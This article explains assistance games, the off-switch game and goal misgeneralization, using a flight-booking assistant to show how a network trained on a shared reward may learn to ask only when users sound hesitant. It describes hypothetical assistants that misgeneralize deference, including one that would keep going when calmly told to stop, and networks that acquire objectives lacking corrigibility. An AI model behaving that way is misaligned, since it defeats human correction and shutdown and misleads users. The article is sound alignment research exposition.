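# Goal misgeneralization in agents trained on assistance-game rewards

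## Assistance games and the two rules an assistant can learn

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a human and an AI assistant share a goal and earn the same reward, but only the human knows what the goal is. The assistant therefore does best by watching the human, considering several possible goals, and asking or waiting when a mistake would be worse than the delay. The model interests researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because the assistant can treat a human's objection as evidence about the goal, which gives it a reason to accept correction.

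Most of the theory describes an ideal player. A developer who wanted such an assistant today would probably train a neural network on the game's reward, and a network can earn a high reward in training without reasoning as the ideal player does. It might learn to ask a question whenever the human sounds unsure, because humans who sounded unsure in training usually made requests that needed clarifying. When a human's tone no longer indicates whether a request is clear, that network asks pointless questions and, worse, stays silent when it should ask. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization.

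### The parts of the game

The model has two sources. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, defined the "hidden-goal MDP". An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of planning: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state, and a reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem into a true two-player game, often known by the initials CIRL. In the notation of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, who trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, the game consists of:

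- a set of states S, which both players see (in Minecraft, the blocks in place, the players' positions and what they carry);
- two sets of actions, one for the human and one for the assistant;
- a set Θ of possible goal parameters, of which the human sees the actual one, θ, and the assistant does not (in Minecraft, the finished house);
- a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players receive and which depends on the state, both actions and θ (in Minecraft, +1 for each block correctly placed or removed and −1 for each mistake);
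- a probability distribution over starting states and goals, another over the next state given the current state and actions, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy π_H takes in the state and θ. The assistant's policy π_R takes in the whole history of states and actions, because, as Fern and colleagues point out, an early action may hold evidence about the goal that the current state no longer shows. If R_t is the shared reward at step t and the game lasts T steps, the pair of policies earns

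J(π_H, π_R) = E[ R_1 + γR_2 + γ²R_3 + … + γ^(T−1)R_T ],

where E stands for the average over goals, starting states and all the chance in the players' choices and the world. An assistant policy that makes J as large as possible for one particular human policy is a *best response* to that human.

Fern and colleagues' 2014 model treats the human as part of the environment, with fixed behavior, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2016 model treats the human as a player who can choose to teach. In the 2016 example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. At θ = 0.49, a person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to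 make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 from the robot's items. The reward has no term for teaching, but teaching benefits the person because the two players share the result.

### How the assistant's belief changes

A belief, in this setting, is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. The assistant starts from the known distribution of goals and updates it by Bayes' rule each time the human acts:

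new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × π_H(a | s, θ).

The last factor is the probability that a human with goal θ would take action a in state s. It raises the weight of goals that make the observed action likely relative to goals that make it unlikely. The assistant then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the robot in the office example begins with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the person makes two staples only when θ is below 1/3. After seeing two staples, the robot spreads its belief evenly from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. If the person instead makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2, the same observation leaves the robot with a mean of 1/4. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this dependence of the robot's belief on the human's whole policy, and not just on the action the robot sees, as a distinctive feature of assistance games. An assistant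 with a wrong model of the human can therefore reach a wrong belief even when its arithmetic is correct.

When the human's policy is fixed, the assistant faces a single-agent problem. The human's actions then have known probabilities given the state and θ, and θ is the only thing the assistant can't observe. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. Fern and colleagues describe it as a collection of ordinary MDPs, one per goal, with the assistant placed in one of them at the start and unable to see which. A best response to the fixed human is exactly an optimal solution of this POMDP, a result that Laidlaw and colleagues credit to later work by Shah and others.

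Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the harder problem of choosing both policies together also reduces to a POMDP, and that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. The belief is therefore a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that an assistant could discard the rest of the history and still act optimally. The theorem does not imply that every high-scoring policy computes a belief.

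Only small assistance games can be solved exactly. Fern and colleagues showed that even deterministic hidden-goal problems are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems solvable with a modest amount of memory. By Laidlaw and colleagues' count, most earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, while their Minecraft game has more than 10^400. A table listing a probability for each of those goals would be too long to store, so the assistant has to approximate its belief about the goal.

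### Why deferring pays

Uncertainty about θ affects what an assistant should do only when the assistant can still learn more about θ. If it can't, it should act on the average value of θ, as the office robot does once the person has finished. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the clearest case in which the assistant can still learn more.

A robot has an action in mind. The action is worth u to the human, where u may be negative, and the robot has only a belief about u. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and let the human decide. Without the human, the robot can get max(E[u], 0): it acts if the action looks good on average and otherwise switches off. A rational human who knows u allows the action when it is worth having and stops it when it is not, so the result is worth max(u, 0) whatever u turns out to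 be. Deferring is therefore never worse:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The proof is that max(u, 0) is at least u and at least 0 in every possible case, so its average is at least E[u] and at least 0. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot's belief gives some probability to both positive and negative u. For instance, if +1 and −1 are equally likely, leaving the choice to the human has an expected value of 1/2, while the robot's own choice has an expected value of 0. The paper compares this result to a theorem of decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. In the paper's analysis of a bell-shaped belief, the advantage of deferring grows as the belief widens, shrinks as the mean moves away from zero in either direction, and vanishes as the robot becomes certain.

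Deferring has this advantage only if the human's decision depends on u. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[u], and the robot would do at least as well by deciding alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a human who makes mistakes, more often when little is at stake. A robot that is fairly sure of itself should then sometimes overrule a very unreliable human. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. The game also leaves out the value of the human's time. So the ideal assistant does not always defer, and how much it defers depends on how uncertain it is about u, what is at stake, and how reliable the human's answer is.

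### What training puts into a network

An engineer could build in the belief about the goal by hand. Fern and colleagues did this with one component that computed the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule and another that used those probabilities to choose an action. This did not guarantee that the assistant would ask questions, because their simplest method of choosing scored each action as if all doubt about the goal would disappear after one step, and so gave no credit for gathering information. They expected that a small amount of look-ahead search would be enough to handle questions, but did not test this.

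Reinforcement learning instead trains a network, a large adjustable function, by trial and error on a reward. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) used a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, with an output layer that turned this summary into a probability for each action. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a standard training loop with proximal policy optimization (PPO). At the start of each episode, the program draws a goal from a training set. A *human model*, a simulated human with a fixed policy, acts on that goal, and the network acts on its observations. The program adds up the shared reward. It then computes how a small change to each of the network's weights would affect the probability of the actions taken, and shifts the weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. People call these small steps, repeated over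 many episodes, gradient descent on the reward.

The program in this loop uses θ only to run the simulated human and to compute the reward. The network receives a history and returns action probabilities, and training never compares anything inside the network with the answer that Bayes' rule would give. A network may come to compute something like a belief because doing so earns reward. But J depends only on what the policy does in the histories that training produces, so two networks that act alike in all of those histories have the same J, even if one tracks the goal and the other reacts to the punctuation.

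Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the two 2016 papers, was cautious about applying the theory to real systems. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He presumed that anyone who built one into a system would combine explicit Bayesian inference over objectives with some way of optimizing the policy, and he thought the inference methods of the time could not track the uncertainty that a dangerous system would require. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, has since given efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for games that the same two players repeat many times. The guarantees hold for those algorithms and do not extend to a network trained with PPO.

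### Goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure by behavior. A system misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new situation, it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behavior fits some other goal instead, even though the reward in training was correct. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a narrower definition, in which the system must earn little reward in the new situation while its behavior is better explained by pursuit of some reward than by an aimless policy. The paper's best-known agent learned to run to the end of a video-game level, where the coin had always been, and often ran past the coin once the researchers moved it.

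A wrong reward produces a different failure. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for each bit of dirt it picks up, the best policy is to dump the dirt and pick it up again, and a robot that does so has learned exactly what the reward specified. Incompetence is also a different failure. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still navigated skilfully past every obstacle, but it followed the guide and collected penalty after penalty.

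A *proxy goal* is a goal or rule that earns about as much reward as the intended one in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. Examples are running to the end of the level and following the guide. A *distinguishing case* is a situation in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different actions. When training contains no such cases, or so few that they barely affect the score, the reward does not determine which of the two the network learns. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to the network's inductive biases (its built-in leaning toward some solutions) and to chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. Langosco and colleagues expect the network to learn the proxy when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or brings reward more often.

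Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers a habit of asking questions at the wrong moments. In one of their examples, a language model that had seen only sums with unknown values asked the user "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2. They describe its misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering. One could object that such a habit is too slight to call a goal, and the objection has some force under Langosco and colleagues' definition, since a habit need not look like the pursuit of anything.

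Assistance games can also fail in a second way that is easy to confuse with goal misgeneralization. If real people behave differently from the simulated human used in training, an assistant that has learned a perfect best response to that simulated human, including the belief the response depends on, will draw wrong conclusions about real people. The error is in the human model, so a training method that better prevents the assistant from learning a proxy would not fix it.

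### Two rules for when to ask

A program that books flights might be trained on simulated users who write hesitantly ("I guess", "maybe Friday?") when they have left something out of their request, and firmly when they have given every detail. At least two rules would do well in this training. Under *uncertainty-driven deference*, the program defers more when it is less certain what the user wants, so it asks when several bookings remain plausible and a wrong one would be a serious mistake. Under *cue-driven deference*, it responds to surface features that accompanied uncertainty in training, so it asks when the message sounds hesitant. As long as hesitant tone and missing detail go together, the program asks the same users and earns the same reward under either rule.

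Now a user wants to go to San José, which might be the city in California or the capital of Costa Rica. (The airlines' usual spelling drops the accent in both.)

| Situation | Uncertainty-driven program | Cue-driven program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm message that names no country | Asks which city | Books one of them |
| Hesitant message that gives country, date and flight number | Books | Asks |
| Hesitant message that names no country, from a user whose calendar shows a hotel in Costa Rica that day | Books, or asks only to confirm | Asks |
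| The user has answered the question in full but still sounds hesitant | Books | Asks again |
| Hesitant message that names no country, for a ticket the user can cancel free of charge | Asks less readily | Asks as before |

Failing to ask is the worse error. A needless question wastes a few seconds, while the confident user in the top row ends up with a ticket to the wrong country. The same distinction applies to other forms of deference, including accepting shutdown. The off-switch result concerns a robot that is willing to wait because of its belief about u. A robot that had learned to yield only to an agitated voice would carry on when someone calmly told it to stop.

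Sensitivity to tone alone does not show that a program is cue-driven, because hesitation can be evidence. If hesitant users really do leave things out more often, an ideal assistant applying Bayes' rule will also widen its belief on reading "I guess". But the wording affects the ideal assistant only through that belief, so tone should make no further difference once other evidence has settled the question, as in the row with the full answer. A good experiment therefore varies the wording and the belief given by Bayes' rule one at a time, holding the other fixed. In a game with a handful of goals, an experimenter who wrote the human model can calculate the correct belief at every step and compare it with how often the assistant asks, but this is not possible in a game with 10^400 goals.

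The clearest test cases for distinguishing the two rules are messages that the simulated human could have written but seldom did. If no firm user in training ever left out the country, the human model gives that message a probability of zero for every goal. Bayes' rule is then undefined, so nothing the program does counts as a departure from the best response to the training human. If a firm user leaves out the country once in a thousand episodes, the correct belief is well defined, and the cue-driven program's rule causes at most one wrong ticket in a thousand, a loss that training may be too noisy to remove.

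## What the assistance reward pays for

Training removes a bad habit of asking questions only if the habit lowers the reward during training. A small version of the flight-booking game is enough to calculate the reduction. The program makes one booking for each user, earning +1 for the right booking and −1 for a wrong one. Before booking, it may ask one question, which reveals the user's goal but lowers the reward by 0.1.

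### The asking threshold

Let p be the probability that the program's belief assigns to the leading goal, meaning the most probable one. Booking for that goal at once earns, on average,

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

Asking first earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because the program then knows what to book. The optimal assistant therefore asks when 2p − 1 is less than 0.9, which happens when its leading goal has a probability below 0.95. Even a program that is 90% sure should ask, since booking at once would earn only 0.8. For other prices, the same comparison gives

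ask when p < 1 − c / (g + l),

where c is the cost of the question, g the gain from a right booking and l the loss from a wrong one. If a ticket to the wrong country cost 9 points instead of 1, the program should ask unless it was at least 99% sure.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, put the same prices on a harder game. A shopper refers to an object in a store, as in "What size is that jacket?", and the assistant has to identify the object. Each question reveals a single attribute, such as the brand or the price, and the assistant may ask up to three. The average reward depends only on how often the assistant is right and how much it asks:

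mean reward = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × (average number of questions).

A question therefore increases the expected reward when it raises the chance of a right final answer by more than five percentage points. An assistant that never asks has to guess, and a guess among three equally likely jackets earns −1/3 on average. An assistant that always asks loses reward by asking about jackets that were never in doubt.

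A question can remove a great deal of uncertainty and still be worth nothing. The program may not know whether the user wants a vegetarian meal, but if the only flight serves no food, the answer cannot change the booking. For this reason Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticize methods that choose questions by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty. Their own assistant uses a language model to play an assistance game in conversation, and it asks only when

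V_ask > V_act.

Here V_act is the expected value of acting on the current belief. V_ask is the expected value of acting on the updated belief, averaged over the answers the user might give, minus the penalty for making the user read the question and write an answer. The threshold of 0.95 applies in the special case where any answer fully identifies the user's goal and the first booking is final.

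If the user can correct a mistake, asking first is less useful. Suppose that a wrong first attempt lowers the reward by d, which includes the user's effort to object, and that the second attempt is always right. The reward for acting at once is then 1 − (1 − p)d, so asking gives a higher reward only when (1 − p)d is more than 0.1. For a 50/50 request, d has to exceed 0.2. If d is 0.1 or less, the program should never ask, however uncertain it is. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct wrong answers easily, their assistant often found no benefit in asking first. An assistant may therefore seldom ask because the user can easily correct its mistakes, even if its belief is excellent.

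### Two rules with the same score

In the game where the first booking is final, half of the training requests are ambiguous, with two cities equally likely, and the users who send them write hesitantly. The other half are clear, and their senders write firmly. A program that follows its belief asks about every ambiguous request, earning 0.9, and books every clear one, earning 1, for an average of 0.95. A program that asks whenever the user sounds hesitant asks the same users, so it also averages 0.95.

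If half the users in deployment are confident but make ambiguous requests, and the other half are hesitant but make clear ones, the belief rule still earns an average of 0.95. The cue rule's average falls to 0.45 because it books for the confident users without asking, which earns 0 on average, and asks the hesitant users a needless question, which earns 0.9.

| Rule | Average reward in training | Average reward in deployment |
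|---|---|---|
| Ask if the leading goal is below 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ask if the user sounds hesitant | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Always ask | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Never ask | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In deployment the cue rule does slightly worse than never asking, because it asks only the users who do not need to be asked. It does worse than the belief rule by 0.5, of which 0.45 comes from failing to ask when it should and 0.05 from asking needlessly.

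The reward makes this distinction correctly, with a penalty of 0.9 for failing to ask about a 50/50 request and 0.1 for asking a superfluous question. As Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out, a network that learns by imitating an expert's decisions gets no such weighting, because its training loss counts either error as one mismatch. But a penalty affects learning only when the agent incurs it. Following the cue rule leads to neither error in any episode of this training set, so even these well-chosen penalties do not discourage it.

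### The value of a few distinguishing cases

Suppose that 1% of the training episodes are distinguishing cases, half of them confident users with ambiguous requests and half hesitant users with clear ones. The cue rule then loses

0.005 × 0.9 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.005

per episode. It earns 0.945 where the belief rule earns 0.95, and gradient descent has only this difference to work with. Changing the price of a question doesn't help. At a price c, a missing question costs 1 − c and a needless one costs c, and the two still add up to 1.

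An experimenter who ran each rule separately would need about 2,300 episodes of each for a difference of 0.005 to reach two standard errors. Reinforcement learning often uses millions of episodes, so random variation alone would not obscure the difference for long. But a network learning by trial and error has to try the better action before reward can reinforce it.

A simplified network shows how much this matters. Let a separate adjustable number z control the probability q of asking in each kind of episode, through the usual formula q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If a kind of episode makes up a share f of training, and asking beats acting there by Δ, then increasing z slightly changes the average reward at the rate

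f × Δ × q(1 − q).

At the start of training, with q = 0.5, the rate for the common hesitant and ambiguous requests is 0.495 × 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.11. Suppose the network later asks confident users only 1% of the time. The rate for confident and ambiguous requests is then 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.0099, which is 2,500 times smaller. It is about 99 times smaller because these requests are rarer, and about 25 times smaller again because the network seldom asks confident users. Real networks share weights between kinds of episode, and many optimizers enlarge small steps, so the factor of 2,500 is only a rough guide. But it explains why the order of learning matters. Once tone has brought the reward close to its maximum, little pressure remains to learn anything else.

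Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale rewards to run from 0 to 1 and call a policy approximately optimal if its average reward is within some slack ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing cases in training is no larger than ε, then some approximately optimal policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and earns substantially less than it could. The booking program counts as approximately optimal with even less slack. Its loss of 0.005 on a scale from −1 to +1 is 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its share of distinguishing cases is 0.01. The theorem requires more slack because it also covers games in which each distinguishing case can cost the whole reward.

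The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used PPO to train agents to guide a mouse through mazes. In one game, the cheese usually lay in the top-left corner, so the proxy was "go to the corner". In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish. In a third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, with too few keys in training and too many afterwards. Ordinary training produced the intended behavior once about 10% of levels were distinguishing levels in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. Much longer training helped only slightly in the dish game. Because 1% was enough in one game but far too little in the others, the paper also studies training that seeks out the levels where an agent falls furthest short. The mice did not have to infer a hidden human goal, so these percentages do not carry over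 directly to assistants.

### How training can produce Bayesian behavior

There is a strong theoretical reason to expect the belief rule, or something that behaves like it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analyzes networks with memory that train on many short tasks drawn at random. The network's weights stay fixed during a task, so any adaptation to that task must happen in its memory. The best possible policy under this training behaves like a Bayesian learner whose prior is the training distribution of tasks.

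A bag of coins shows why. Half of the coins land heads 80% of the time, and the other half land heads 20% of the time. A network watches one coin at a time and predicts each toss, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the actual result. Nobody tells it which kind of coin it is watching. After one head, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.8 to the first kind, so the next toss should land heads with probability

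0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The network can arrive at 0.68 without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Because the coins are sampled at random, the training sequences that begin with a head come from different coins in the proportions Bayes' rule would give. Of these sequences, 68% continue with another head, and the average loss is lowest when the prediction matches that frequency.

The same holds for actions. Collect all the training episodes in which an assistant has seen the same history h. The human model produced these histories, so each goal θ occurs among them with exactly the probability P(θ | h) that Bayes' rule assigns. The average reward for taking action a is therefore

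Σ_θ P(θ | h) × Q(h, a; θ),

where Q(h, a; θ) is the reward that follows on average if the goal is θ and the assistant behaves optimally afterwards. An assistant that picks the action with the highest average picks the action that is best under the correct belief. In the booking game, half of the hesitant users with ambiguous requests want each city, so booking averages 0, asking averages 0.9, and the reward favors the question. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, the shared reward encourages the robot to learn just as it encourages the human to teach.

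Small networks reach this optimum in practice. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) compared recurrent networks with exact Bayesian solutions on prediction tasks and on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The networks' behavior was virtually indistinguishable from the exact solutions. In one illustration, networks trained on episodes of 20 steps also stayed close to the Bayesian solution when run for 30.

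The theoretical result depends on demanding conditions. The network must be large enough to represent the optimal policy, and its memory must hold everything in the history that matters. Training must draw enough samples from the distribution of tasks, and it must reach the minimum of the loss, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. Similar conditions mattered in experiments with up to 2^24 tasks, which researchers made by scrambling images of handwritten digits and shuffling their labels. According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), a learning method that generalized emerged in those experiments only when the model was large enough and the set of tasks was rich enough.

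An experiment in *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) shows how badly the assumption about the minimum can fail. An agent repeatedly chooses between a lever that always gives a reward of 0 and a lever whose average reward changes from episode to episode, centered on −1. Trying the uncertain lever lowers expected reward at first, but the agent gains later if the lever turns out to be good. Exact calculation shows that the agent should explore if average rewards vary widely between episodes and it has time to use what it learns. If they vary little, or if each pull is so noisy that learning would take too long, it should never touch the uncertain lever. An assistant near the end of a conversation is in a similar position, because it has little time left to use the answer to a question it asks.

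Most networks matched the calculation. Lange and Sprekeler then trained 1,000 networks just inside the region where exploring is optimal, differing only in their random starting points. Some explored, while others never pulled the uncertain lever. Near the boundary, the two strategies earn almost the same reward and the strategies between them earn less, so a network that starts near one tends to stay there. Farther from the boundary, all the networks behaved alike. The networks that never explored had learned a fixed habit and did not react to a misleading cue, so the experiment is only an analogy for the booking program. Still, the trouble arose when two quite different strategies earned nearly equal rewards, which also happens when only 1% of cases distinguish them.

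### What the Bayesian result leaves open

Even a network that reaches the optimum is Bayesian only with respect to its training distribution. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to work out a hidden list of eight numbers from up to 16 noisy examples. When training used no more than about 64 different lists, the network behaved like a Bayesian for whom only those lists were possible, so it did very well on them and poorly on new ones.

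An assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose it learns from 64 simulated goals and acquires a perfect belief over them. If a user has a different goal, that goal will resemble some of the 64 more than others. As evidence accumulates, the belief may settle on the closest match, and the assistant may stop asking even though the match is wrong. Uncertainty would drive its deference throughout, and tone would play no part in the failure.

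With many more training lists, the transformers handled new ones well. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 lists, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Below it, more examples of each list moved the network toward the Bayesian solution for the training lists alone, while above it, they moved the network toward the best solution for all lists, including unseen ones. To approach that second solution, the network had to move away from the optimum of its training loss. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while larger networks raised it. So developers should not always want training to reach the minimum, as the theorem requires. The experiment tested predictions of numbers, though, so we can't infer from its thresholds how many goals an assistant needs.

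The result also leaves open which computation inside the network produces the behavior. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that helps a person cook either a sandwich or tomato soup without knowing which. The robot can follow a conditional plan: prepare meat now, then add bread if the person prepares bread, or tomatoes if the person prepares tomatoes. A planner uses a belief about which dish the person wants to choose the best plan, but the robot needs only the resulting list of instructions, which contains no probabilities. A network could store such a list and match the Bayesian assistant in every training episode.

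Ortega and colleagues note that trained networks tend to keep more internal states than a task requires, and that these states differ between training runs. Networks that behave identically can therefore have many different internal arrangements, so researchers have had to compare the networks' internals directly with Bayesian solutions to find out which arrangements occur.

### When a belief is the cheaper solution

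A stored list of instructions becomes unwieldy as games grow. In the cooking game, the person has four options at each step: bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. Ten steps allow more than a million (4^10) sequences of human actions, and a complete plan needs an instruction for each one that can occur. A belief over two recipes, however, is a single number, and one rule updates it after every step. A network of limited size trained on a small sample of the sequences will fit the rule more easily than the list.

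A large number of possible goals strengthens the case for a belief over them if the goals consist of separate details. Twenty independent yes-or-no preferences make about a million possible goals, but an assistant can track them with twenty probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried a version of this, dividing the user's intent into components and updating each separately. A surface cue such as tone can indicate at most that the user has left something out, not what it was. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game, an assistant chooses among eleven attributes to ask about, and repeating one wastes a turn. Asking well there requires some record of which objects are still possible.

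However, deciding what to ask and deciding whether to ask are separate problems, and a network may solve them differently. It could read the request carefully to find the missing detail and still ask about it only when the user is hesitant. A large number of goals pushes the network to choose its questions well, but does much less to teach it when to ask. Superficial features can also affect the assistant's belief about what the user wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider using a language model's own probabilities to judge how well a message fits a possible intent, but warn that these often change with typos and text length. A spelling mistake could then make an assistant with an explicit belief more uncertain.

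How much a cue's unreliability matters depends on the penalty for asking a question. Let e be the share of training episodes in which tone misleads, split evenly between the two kinds as before. The cue rule loses 0.5e per episode, which is 0.005 at e = 0.01, as before, and 0.05 at e = 0.1. A program that always asks also loses 0.05, so when e is above 0.1, a program that can detect only tone should ignore it and always ask. The reward for learning to read the request itself therefore never exceeds 0.05 per episode in this game, however unreliable the cue becomes. If the penalty for a question were 0.4 instead of 0.1, always asking would lose 0.2, and reading the request would be worth up to four times as much. A developer who lowers the penalty to encourage asking also weakens the incentive to learn when to ask.

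Existing data can favor simple rules too. Of the 11,082 training episodes that Khebour and Krishnaswamy built from recorded shopping dialogues, 7,405 need no question and 2,613 need one. Whenever the request is clear, the list of candidates contains a single object. An assistant could answer immediately in those cases and otherwise ask one well-chosen question before answering. It would be right in about nine episodes out of ten without tracking a belief across several answers. Only 162 episodes need exactly three questions. The researchers generated 18,600 more episodes for a first stage of training by imitation, to give the network more practice with longer exchanges.

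## The inner-alignment argument and its replies

Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, considers assistance games a good mathematical description of what people should want from an AI system. He does not work on them, mainly because he doubts that training a large network on such a game would produce the reasoning that makes the ideal assistant safe. His argument runs as follows:

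1. Deep learning is a search over programs for one that scores well in training.
2. The intelligent work is done by the program that the search finds, and not by the search.
3. An assistance game therefore makes the system safe only if that program itself keeps track of its uncertainty about what humans want and narrows it by watching them.
4. Training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs.
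5. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs. Some reason like the ideal assistant and some do not.

So a developer cannot tell from a high score on the assistance reward which kind of program training has found. The argument leaves open how likely a bad program is, and people who accept all five premises still disagree about that.

The problem's standard name, *inner alignment*, comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish *outer alignment*, the match between the training objective and what the programmers intend, from inner alignment, the match between the training objective and the objective the trained system pursues. They also foresaw the difficulty for assistance games, arguing that even if someone found an objective that would make a rational agent accept correction, a network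 trained on it might acquire a different objective that lacks this property.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, raises a separate objection about outer alignment. He argues that a rule for updating beliefs about human goals is only as good as the goal it converges on, so writing the rule just restates the problem of specifying a goal, and the uncertainty is a distraction. Shah replies that fixed goals tend to be wrong because people must put so much information into them at the start, whereas an assistant can keep gathering information. He grants that this works only if the assistant's model of the human is right.

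### Where the intelligence comes from

The first premise uses "program" loosely, to cover a table of stored responses as well as a planner. Gradient descent also doesn't search all possible programs, and its small steps affect what it finds. Hubinger and colleagues argue informally that such a process first builds the parts that improve performance without help from other parts. A tone detector improves the booking program as soon as it works, but an estimate of how likely each city is doesn't help until another part of the network uses it to decide whether to ask. By this reasoning, a network would tend to learn a proxy first and the intended behavior later, if at all.

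Whether the learned program does the intelligent work depends on how engineers build the system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent called PlaNet that combines learned models with a hand-written planning procedure. It generates many possible sequences of actions, uses one learned model to predict where each sequence leads and another to estimate the reward, and refines its plan accordingly. The designers of a system like this could also decide where a belief about θ goes and what the planner does with it.

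Shah's doubts do not extend to that kind of system. He has called most objections to assistance games weak. He would be excited to see more work on them if powerful AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search. Instead, he expects powerful AI to come from scaled-up deep learning, before anyone has good techniques for handling explicit probabilities over a very large number of possible goals. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained falls between the two designs because it has a separate output for predicting the goal.

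The framework's best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both of the 2016 papers with Hadfield-Menell. AAAI's award announcement, *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), gives his key result as "assistance game solvers are provably beneficial". Russell says in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* that the proof holds under certain assumptions. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls for technologies that respond to human values "by their very constitution", and makes initial uncertainty about human preferences one of three design principles. These claims are about a machine that solves the game, or one that engineers build to be uncertain about those preferences. A network that scored well in a sample of training episodes may be neither, so Shah's argument is consistent with Russell's theorem but limits what a developer can conclude from it.

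Hadfield-Menell claims less than Russell, and Shah would have little to dispute in his position. He told AXRP that designing a current system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own. He expected the theory to help by showing researchers what to work on, above all better estimates of uncertainty about what people value, but said it offers targets without explaining how to reach them. He did expect nearer-term systems to benefit from explicit uncertainty about their objectives.

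Explicit planning does not remove the problem entirely. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a designer who writes the planner by hand and trains only a model of the objective still has no guarantee of how that model will behave in new situations. Ngo and colleagues add that better predictions of the world can then make matters worse, because the system plans more competently toward the wrong goal. Suppose a booking assistant's goal predictor has learned that firm users always mean California. If a firm user means a place in another country, the planner will not ask, and a better planner will find a better fare to California.

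### Whether the program itself must be uncertain

A skeptic can most easily reject the third premise. The cooking robot with a complete list of instructions holds no belief, yet it helps as well as a robot that does. If a program behaved correctly in every situation it would ever meet, how it reasoned would not matter. The premise matters because real assistants meet situations that training did not include, and uncertainty about the goal, unlike a stored list, is supposed to carry over to them.

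Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, defend *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behavior, and question whether there is any fact about a network's goal beyond its behavior. They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies in a pond where nearly every small black dot in the air is a fly. Fodor thought that natural selection could never settle whether the frog aims at flies or at black dots, since both aims catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog never had such a precise aim, and that selection only needs to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter.

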